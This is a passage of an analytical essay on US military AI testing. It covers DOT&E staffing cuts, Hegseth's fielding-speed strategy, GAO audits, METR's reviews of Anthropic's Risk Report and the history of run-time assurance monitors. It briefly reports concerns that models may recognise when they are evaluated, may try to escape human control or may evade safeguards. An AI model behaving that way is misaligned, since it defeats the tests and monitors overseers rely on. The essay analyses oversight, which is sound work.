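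The successor received about $100 million for pilots and shared infrastructure in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. On the day the Pentagon announced it, the AI office published risk assessments for project leaders, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed two months later. The Pentagon was therefore still producing guidance on assessing AI, but guidance is easier to skip than a formal acceptance of risk.

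Later events have made the worry more plausible. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon's four new contracts for frontier models allow, and that the department had just halved its operational test office.

### Where the argument is weaker

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily begin with a hazard analysis, because the same model may summarise email in one office and plan a raid in another. The developer has no particular accident to put at the top of a fault tree, and nobody knows how many demands will be made on the model each year. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that this makes "general" safety impossible to assess, and conclude that engineers must assess each use. They compare this approach to aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft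 designs rather than vehicles in general.

Starting from a list of intended uses is right for a military buyer, since the Pentagon knows, or can find out, what a unit wants the model for. It helps less with a model about to be released to millions of people, some of whom may want to build a weapon. The developer of such a model needs capability evaluations to find out what the model makes possible before it can list the uses. Khlaaf has herself worked on combining the approaches. In 2022, she and researchers at OpenAI published a hazard analysis framework for models that write code, which the 2025 paper cites as a constructive example.

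Capability tests can also rule out unsuitable systems, though passing them isn't enough to approve one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that benchmarks tied to military missions would reveal problems early and screen out weak products. A translation model that fails on Arabic in a benchmark is unlikely to do better on a bad telephone line. But a high score on general puzzles is little evidence that a model can translate Arabic or cope with a bad line, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right to object when anyone offers it as evidence of fitness for war.

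Their account of military standards is too flattering. The thresholds they admire are supposed to come from democratic deliberation, but an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, calls for reducing risk "to a level acceptable to the managing activity", which is the office buying the system. That office may accept a serious risk because the mission needs the weapon. Starr grouped military organisations with autocracies in how they count harm. His most famous article, from 1969, also inferred acceptable risk largely from accident statistics, on the theory that people had already shown which risks they would tolerate. Civil nuclear regulation fits the democratic ideal better than the Pentagon's risk matrix.

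Not all safety engineers regard the risk matrix as settled. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes replacing the matrix's probability estimates with a measure of how well the designers have controlled each hazard. This measure might suit learned components better, since nobody can yet give a defensible probability for many of their failures.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to rely on average error rates alone. But a commander who decides against a target-recognition system will give the task to someone else, perhaps an exhausted analyst, and to decide sensibly, the commander has to consider that person's mistakes too.

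Their picture of the companies is slightly out of date. They describe "AI safety" advocates as working to speed up military adoption. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September 2026 many researchers and industry leaders wanted to slow AI development because of the risk of losing control of it. Cotra nonetheless shares much of their frustration. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

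### An evaluation under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The misalignment section has definitions, numbered claims with supporting claims, and a list of limitations, which makes it much closer to a traditional safety case than the frameworks Khlaaf and Myers West criticised. Its conclusions are still phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" rather than numbers, though MIL-STD-882 also uses words where a number would be hard to defend.

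Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a disastrous plan poses little danger, whatever its aims, and capability tests can provide evidence that it cannot.

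They could not establish the aims themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR (2026) had already warned in March that a model, unlike a heat sensor, may recognise when it is being evaluated, which weakens the results of alignment tests.

The argument from limited capability also weakens as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

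The October review was light and based entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. The reviewers saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A commander could not learn from any of this how often a model will misread a radio message, but it is relevant to Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about who sets the threshold. In November, with much more access, METR examined the part of the report on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had written that threshold, revised its threshold for automated research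 in the same report, and judged its own models against it. METR could disagree publicly but could not make Anthropic act.

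## The case for fielding faster with less testing, and what has followed

Khlaaf and Myers West think the Pentagon has been too quick to drop demanding tests. Its current leaders think that testing and many other procedures keep useful machines from troops for too long. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the department buys something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the danger to troops, including those who have to fight without a machine still waiting for approval.

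### The argument for speed

The leadership makes its case mainly in two documents. The Department of War (2026) issued the first, Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on 9 January. President Trump signed the second, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026), in June.

Both men start with competition from rivals. Trump writes that rivals kept deploying AI and autonomous technology while earlier American administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Neither offers public evidence of how fast rivals are moving, though both documents provide for classified annexes.

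Hegseth also treats delay as a danger. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now regards barriers, among them test and evaluation, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This implies that slow approval can lead to deaths. The point is serious, and safety engineers can easily miss it because a hazard analysis lists the harm a machine might do, not the harm that continues without it. But Hegseth gives no estimate of how many deaths slow approval has caused.

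His remedy is to test AI while it is in use. The strategy calls for giving operators AI, gathering their feedback "within days not years", and updating it faster than an enemy can adapt. The Navy's update of Aegis software at sea, which Schmidt and colleagues described, shows that this can work even on a warship.

The last part of the argument is that much testing is duplicated. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth says that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E, but he doesn't name them. Some duplication certainly exists, since each service can insist on repeating another's tests. The 2026 strategy addresses a related problem by calling for quicker reciprocity in authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run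 on a military network. That is a good idea, but a security approval doesn't show that a drone can perform tasks such as finding its landing pad.

Whether speed saves lives depends on the machine. Take the cargo drone, and imagine that it would replace trucks on a road where ambushes kill two drivers a month. Let D be the deaths during each month of delay and T the length of the test in months. Let p be the chance of a serious fault, q the chance that the test would find it, and H the deaths it would cause before anyone corrected it in service. Skipping the test saves lives if

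D × T > p × q × H

Suppose a test takes six months and the delay leads to 12 deaths. The drone has a one-in-five chance of a fault, the test finds four faults in five, and an uncorrected fault would kill 20 people. The test would then save 0.2 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses, so the army should send the drone out at once. If the drone carried a warhead and the fault could kill 200 people, the test would save 32 lives on average and the army should wait.

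Saying that troops can correct software in use amounts to claiming that H is small. This is usually true of a model that summarises email. For a weapon, it is true only if somebody notices the fault, reports it and receives a fix before the next strike, and even then the fix cannot help people the fault has already killed. A middle course is for one unit to use the drone on the dangerous road while testing continues elsewhere. Hegseth's "continuous field experimentation" could mean this, or it could mean that use in the field is the only test.

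### What the strategy orders

Hegseth sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. One, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, must measure "deployment velocity" and cycle time for all seven. The published strategy does not distinguish between GenAI.mil and Agent Network in how much delay is acceptable, although that distinction matters most in the formula.

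CDAO must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and which projects keep their funding will depend largely on these figures. The measure of mission impact could in principle count a system's mistakes, but usage could mislead badly, because people may rely heavily on a translation model that is fluent and often wrong.

The strategy's most concrete target is for vendors' latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Hegseth makes this a "primary procurement criterion". He does not forbid testing during the month, and at ten seconds a question, one copy of a model can answer about 260,000 questions in that time. A tester can also run many copies. But the department needs the same month to install the model on its networks, and an exercise with real troops can take longer than that to arrange. The deadline therefore favours automated benchmarks,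 the kind of evidence that Khlaaf and Myers West trust least. The only benchmark Hegseth orders for the models themselves is one for "objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning.

He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate wherever these inhibit rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the department's research and engineering chief, may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production, so the board cannot waive those. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive its testing rules, even though the directive's own waiver clause does not cover them. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn whether it has waived a test.

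### The assurance pillar

Trump's memorandum, issued five months later, is more favourable to testing. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what the system does. Controllability matters for the speed argument because software in use can't be fixed without monitoring it.

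Trump also tells agencies to prioritise research on technologies that provide these four properties. He asks for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. He gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Standard methods could greatly help the research, because suppliers and academics would know what evidence a buyer will accept. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn the four pillars into contract requirements. But White House officials review the methods first, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate". If a method is not published, university groups without security clearances cannot design tools to meet it.

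The two documents are compatible if testing gets faster but stays demanding. This requires skilled people, good data and shared tools, and enough public information exists to check all three.

### Cutting the independent testers

The services' own test agencies run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves their plans for the larger programmes and reports independently on the results. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles jamming in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

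On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one senior executive. He also ordered its contractor support to end within seven days and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. The office would keep its "core statutory function".

GAO audited the results between January and June 2026. It compared the office's structure and staffing before and after the order, interviewed officials at DOT&E, the deputy secretary's office and the department's personnel service, and examined records from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that had supplied much of the contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures for authorised civilian posts, and the last row adds totals to them.

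| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Elsewhere in the same report, GAO puts the starting figure at 126 authorised posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO does not explain the missing 37. The table has no row for a directorate for policy and emerging technologies that the reorganisation abolished, so they may have belonged to it. If so, the office lost the group most likely to have been working out how to test AI. Either way, DOT&E had regained 15 posts by January but was still,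 at best, at about half its former strength.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Of the programmes removed, some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, reports a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because it counts only operational testing while GAO's list also covers live-fire tests. A programme that leaves the list may still go through its service's tests, but without DOT&E's independent oversight.

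Although the list of programmes was shorter, each person had more work. Before the order there were between two and three programmes for every authorised post, depending on which starting figure is right, and by January 2026 there were nearly four. This measure is crude because the posts include administrators, but the staff who assess individual programmes also told GAO that their workload had grown. They said that some of them now covered kinds of warfare they did not know, and that they particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that a drone has to survive.

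GAO concludes that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Stopping the contract also made test data inaccessible for about two months, because the contractor ran the database. Staff, whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But an undocumented fault would be hard to confirm, so the absence of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance.

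The Pentagon increasingly buys through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that bypasses some normal steps, and the law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee programmes on that route. An order to keep only the functions required by statute therefore removes most protection from the fastest-moving programmes. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 out of roughly 110. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

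The case for speed rests on reducing T in the formula. Removing test reviewers does not obviously reduce T, and could make a programme wait longer for an answer. It does reduce q, the chance that somebody finds the fault.

### What the reorganisation improved

GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, and found that the office gained a technical director and a combined area for space and strategic warfare. It made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should make oversight of fast-track programmes explicit and whether the Pentagon needs its own test database.

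The Pentagon's testing policies did need reform. In a December report on them, about six months after Hegseth's order, GAO (2025) observed that software drives weapon programmes more than ever. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found that the policies for the main acquisition routes largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. Early involvement takes more work from testers at the start, but it can save time, and faults cost less to fix before production. By August, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

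Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, made that complaint in a letter to Hegseth on 12 August 2026 and asked what analysis had justified the cuts. Congress had demanded a report on the effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law. DOT&E had not delivered one by May, though it was analysing its workload.

Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department publicly defends the cuts as saving money. In the Department of War's budget listing, the operational testing account falls from $336.1 million in 2026 to a request of $112.4 million for 2027. The saving is large but smaller than Hegseth projected, and some of the work may have moved to other accounts. The 2026 defence authorisation act had already required the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to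 fulfil its legal duties.

The letter's other complaint, which concerns researchers more directly, is that DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Those reports were among the few places where a civilian engineer could learn how particular weapons had failed in realistic conditions. POGO (2026) has put copies of the reports and oversight lists in a public archive, but the archive cannot replace future reports.

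### Responsible AI without the staff

The Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which it calls "Responsible AI," was originally meant to speed up adoption. In a 2022 plan, officials argued that people adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it. GAO explained in October 2026 that CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to provide those reasons through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to remove regulatory obstacles.

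The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog that quotes the report at length. CDAO blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force officials said they had trouble during the gap finding out what other parts of the department were doing. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete.

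GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Six had identified risks in operational use. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

That last answer is a problem for the plan to correct software in use, because if nobody watches the outputs, the first sign of a fault may be an accident. GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes that the survey ran from June to August 2025, so these gaps in monitoring predate Hegseth's January 2026 strategy.

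Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the principles come from a memo and are not binding. A project manager with a deadline can set them aside without breaking a rule. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

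CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 it moved under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared that this would reduce its influence, but Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change was an opportunity "to move much more quickly". That may well be true of delivering AI to users, which is a different task from testing it.

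### The shared test tools

CDAO's main contribution to testing research is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing AI models. The Department of War describes it as a service to military programmes, laboratories, companies and universities. In principle, it is the best answer to the complaint about duplication. Forty programme offices could use one well-made tool to check how a camera network performs in fog, and a tester could rerun it on every update in a few hours.

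The tools do not reach everyone who needs them. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data and algorithms. Some tests need only a model's answers, but others need access to its inner workings, which research funding cannot provide if the tester's contract does not grant it.

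It is unclear whether JATIC still has its own funding. ExecutiveGov lists it among CDAO's priorities in the 2025 budget, alongside work on best practice for assurance cases. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows no money requested for that budget line in 2026 and describes how officials are consolidating and realigning Responsible AI funds. A new $402.8 million line, described in HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities Software Pilot Program*, absorbs several earlier data and AI efforts and may include the test tools. JATIC was still on the department's website in July 2026. It most likely survives inside a larger budget, where it must compete with products that score better on deployment speed.

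### A bill about suppliers

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon demand more information from its largest AI suppliers. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), a company with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to describe its security practices and say who can access its model weights. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. It would also have to certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate.

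The duty to report worrying behaviour, such as a model evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt, would give the Pentagon a record of failures, which it now lacks. But the bill mainly concerns spies, thieves and saboteurs. It would not require a supplier to show how often a model misreads a radio message, and the guidance it proposes in addition to the reporting rules would be voluntary.

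### Why weak demand matters to researchers

A supplier pays for test evidence when the evidence helps it win a contract. For example, a company might be deciding whether to spend $2 million on a thorough study of its landing network. Winning the contract would bring a profit of $30 million, and good evidence would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points if the buyer considers it. If the buyer is certain to consider it, the study is worth $3 million and the company should pay for it. If the chance of that is only one in three, the study is worth $1 million, and the company would do better to spend the money on delivering its next model within 30 days.

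Weak oversight can even reward a company for not looking for faults in its product. A company that searches hard will probably find some and have to repair or disclose them, while a competitor that never looked can truthfully report that it knows of none. An independent office like DOT&E removes this advantage by examining both products. With fewer examiners, the careful company is more likely to be the only one reporting faults.

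Researchers feel the effect later because DARPA funds new methods in advance. Without a buyer afterwards, a method may never get past its demonstration, as happened to much of the work on proofs after HACMS. Researchers also hear less about failures in the field, and may choose their next problems from benchmarks because those are what they have access to. DOT&E has urged the department to recruit and keep testers who understand AI. These testers would have brought researchers the harder problems.

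Pressure for speed could still help some kinds of research. A department that updates its models every month has strong reason to want tests that finish overnight, reliable simulations, and ways to predict a new model's performance from an old one's. Ender's Foundry, one of the seven Pace-Setting Projects, is about simulation. Run-time assurance also becomes more valuable when a system goes into service with less testing, because the monitor may be the only thing left to stop a fault. The same pressure would hurt slower methods, such as hazard analysis and long trials with ordinary troops, which find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

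Trump's instruction to prioritise research on reliability could therefore produce more papers and tools, while Hegseth's deadlines leave fewer people to use them. Congress wants a common assessment framework by June 2027. That framework may increase demand for such papers and tools more than either document, if it requires the services to accept each other's evidence and they still employ enough people to review it.

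## Would these methods exist without defence money?

Funding records show who paid for a method, but not whether or when another sponsor would have stepped in if that one had refused. The best available evidence comes from tracing one method from its origins into use, asking who else was ready to pay for it, and comparing it with methods that civilians funded. Run-time assurance suits this approach because its history is unusually well documented and leads to a civilian standard.

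### The parts of a run-time assurance system

The standard is F3269, from ASTM International. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the standard's second edition. The team includes a specialist from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, and the Boeing engineer who chaired the revision.

The complex function is the part that nobody can assure by the usual methods. On the cargo drone, this is the landing network. A purchased autopilot would also count if its maker would not release the source code.

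The input manager checks sensor data before the trusted parts use it, for example by comparing independent measurements. If the barometer shows the drone sinking at three metres a second while the satellite receiver has shown the same height for ten seconds, one of them is wrong.

The safety monitor tracks the drone's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both, and selects which function controls the drone. The switch then passes only that function's commands to the drone. The recovery function is a simple program that keeps the drone safe, perhaps by climbing away from the pad or opening a parachute. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) also allows a human to serve as the recovery function or as the monitored complex function.

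Every component except the complex function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. Suppose an error by the landing network could kill someone, so civil aviation rules would require level A, the strictest. The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach level A. Without this rule, a manufacturer could put an untested monitor around an untested network and call the result safe.

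The rule is demanding but achievable, because the trusted parts are ordinary software that engineers can assure by traditional methods. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating that work. The 2021 edition lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval, because the safety argument rests on the parts that stayed the same. This approach protects only against dangers that the monitor can detect and the recovery function can avert.

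### When the monitor has to act

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 100 metres a second. The monitor has to intervene while the aircraft can still recover, so its designer works backwards from the ground.

The sensors, the monitor, the switch and the controls all take time to respond. If these delays add up to half a second, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second falls 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres before it begins to recover. It then pulls up with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The height it loses before it stops descending is the square of its speed divided by twice the acceleration, or 100² ÷ (2 × 40) = 125 metres. The total is 175 metres, so with a margin of 30 metres for errors in the map and the sensors, the monitor must act at 205 metres.

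| Descent speed | Height lost during the delay | Height lost while pulling up | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 31 m | 86 m |
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 125 m | 205 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 500 m | 630 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the height lost in the pull-up, so a fixed trigger height would be too low for a steep dive and high enough to be a nuisance in a gentle descent.

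The aircraft, 150 metres up and heading for the ground at 100 metres a second, has not hit anything, but no available manoeuvre can save it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, which here means every height above the ground. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states from which the controls can keep the aircraft in the constraint set indefinitely. A monitor that checked only the constraint set would detect no problem until the aircraft crashed.

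Acting too early also causes problems. If the margin were 300 metres, the monitor would repeatedly take control during normal low flying, and the operator would be tempted to disable it. The 2017 edition told manufacturers to minimize false triggers because they undermine users' confidence.

The designer must then ensure that, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, there is a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to build it or forbid operation in that condition. With the figures above, an aircraft 100 metres up can safely descend at no more than about 57 metres a second, so the designer must prevent it from descending faster at that height.

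The gaps in the cargo drone's safeguards would be less clear-cut. Its heat sensor may fail to distinguish a person from concrete that the sun has warmed to body temperature, so there is no monitor for that case. The drone can't climb away on an empty battery, so it has no recovery there. And if the network mistakes a roof for the landing pad, a monitor that checks height and speed will register a normal landing.

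*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises a possible problem for the whole approach, which is that engineers may be unable to define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, with DARPA funding, applied the 2017 standard to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. To provoke errors, the researchers trained the network only on morning pictures and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using satellite navigation, motion sensors and conventional image processing, and a separate program could order the aircraft to slow down or halt. The system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. However, conventional software can find a painted line, and the case for run-time assurance is much weaker where only another neural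 network could recognise the danger.

### Simplex and the factory manager

The main steps in the method's history had these sponsors.

| Date | Step | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Report on the Simplex architecture | US Navy, the civilian agency NIST, and a Pentagon-funded institute |
| 1999 | Trials of Simplex technology in weapon-system avionics | DARPA |
| 2013 | Study of what run-time assurance still lacked | Air Force |
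| 2014 | Ground-collision system enters service on the F-16 | Mainly the Air Force, with NASA |
| 2012–17 | Versions for light aircraft and small drones | NASA |
| 2017, 2021 | ASTM F3269 and its revision | Mostly the committee members' employers, public and private |

Simplex pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that can take over. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi already used the name for this design in a 1995 report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, although Nagarajan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper. All three worked at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which the Pentagon funds at Carnegie Mellon University.

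The report opens with the example of a factory where researchers have found a better way to run a production process. The line manager refuses to install it because the technician who wrote the control software has left, and the last attempt to change the software shut down the whole process. Sha and colleagues wanted to let the factory try new software with a trusted controller as a backup. They built a computer that balanced a pendulum upright and invited audiences to put any bugs they liked into its control program. The computer detected bad control and switched away from it, so the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

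Sha and colleagues say that industry and defence shared this problem, and the first applications they mention are feedback control and radar. The Office of Naval Research, NIST and the SEI each paid part of the cost, though the report does not give their shares. NIST, a civilian agency, was therefore willing to support the idea early, but the people who had it worked at the SEI, which existed because of the Pentagon.

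Military sponsors funded most of the next steps. The SEI's technical history describes two more prototypes, a Navy-funded diving control system and an Air Force-funded study of F-16 manoeuvres. Calloni, DelPrincipe and colleagues (1999) report in *INSERT* that a DARPA programme took the SEI's technology into avionics software for major weapon systems. The SEI says that engineers applied the principles of Simplex to the F-22 and F-35 fighters, though it has reason to overstate its own influence. It also records that the US National Institutes of Health sponsored civilian work that used Simplex to help medical devices operate together safely.

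The phrase "run time assurance" came from industry. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits it to two American contractors, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, which by 2002 were looking for a way to use advanced flight controls. For the study, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) asked university and industry researchers four questions: how to calculate safe limits, how to check them quickly enough in flight, how to guarantee that the monitor meets its deadlines, and how to design all this with computer models. The researchers concluded that much of the technology existed but that there was no common framework for autonomous vehicles. AFRL also paid for a three-year project at Barron Associates, which *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes as starting from Simplex and adding multiple recovery actions.

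Clark and colleagues also expected civilian uses, and they discuss Google's self-driving car, small local power grids and medical devices that adapt to a patient. The National Science Foundation, as well as the Air Force, funded related research. One of its grants, whose record is copied on the website Grantome, supported run-time assurance for wireless sensor networks.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known use of the method protects human pilots. A fighter pilot may pass out in a hard turn, as blood drains from the head, or may lose track of the terrain. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground.

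The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the complex function. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the escape. The principle is the same as in the calculation above, but the system uses a simulation instead of the formula because the ground is not flat and rolling level takes time. The system must not interfere otherwise, and Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* gives "Do not impede the pilot" as one of its requirements.

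Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, was shouting at him over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS rolled the fighter level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-16 descended at an average of about 270 metres a second. At that speed, with the delay and acceleration assumed earlier, the monitor would have to act about 1,100 metres above the ground.

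The research ran from the mid-1980s to 2011, according to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Flight tests of the F-16 version began in 2009 at a NASA centre in California, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force started fitting the system to F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019. An AFRL news report credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and the laboratory's later count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system.

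This is strong evidence that a monitor can take control at the last moment and save lives. Each save is much stronger evidence than a successful test landing because the aircraft was, as far as anyone can tell, about to crash. However, the count comes from an organisation that helped to develop the system, and it omits unnecessary interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's figure that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents is an estimate of its potential, not its record. The record also has limited relevance to neural networks, because Auto GCAS can recognise a coming collision from the aircraft's motion and a map, without inferring the pilot's intentions.

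### From NASA to a civilian standard

From 2012 NASA restructured the software so that engineers could adapt it to almost any aircraft. It also began to work with the FAA on light aircraft and small drones. The FAA had its own reasons to be interested, since Congress had passed a law in 2013 to modernise the certification of small aircraft. Hook and Skoog recall the agency's reaction as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". They worked on the project and may have overstated the FAA's enthusiasm, but the ASTM committee did set up a working group. Skoog says that NASA joined it because of its work with the FAA on Auto GCAS.

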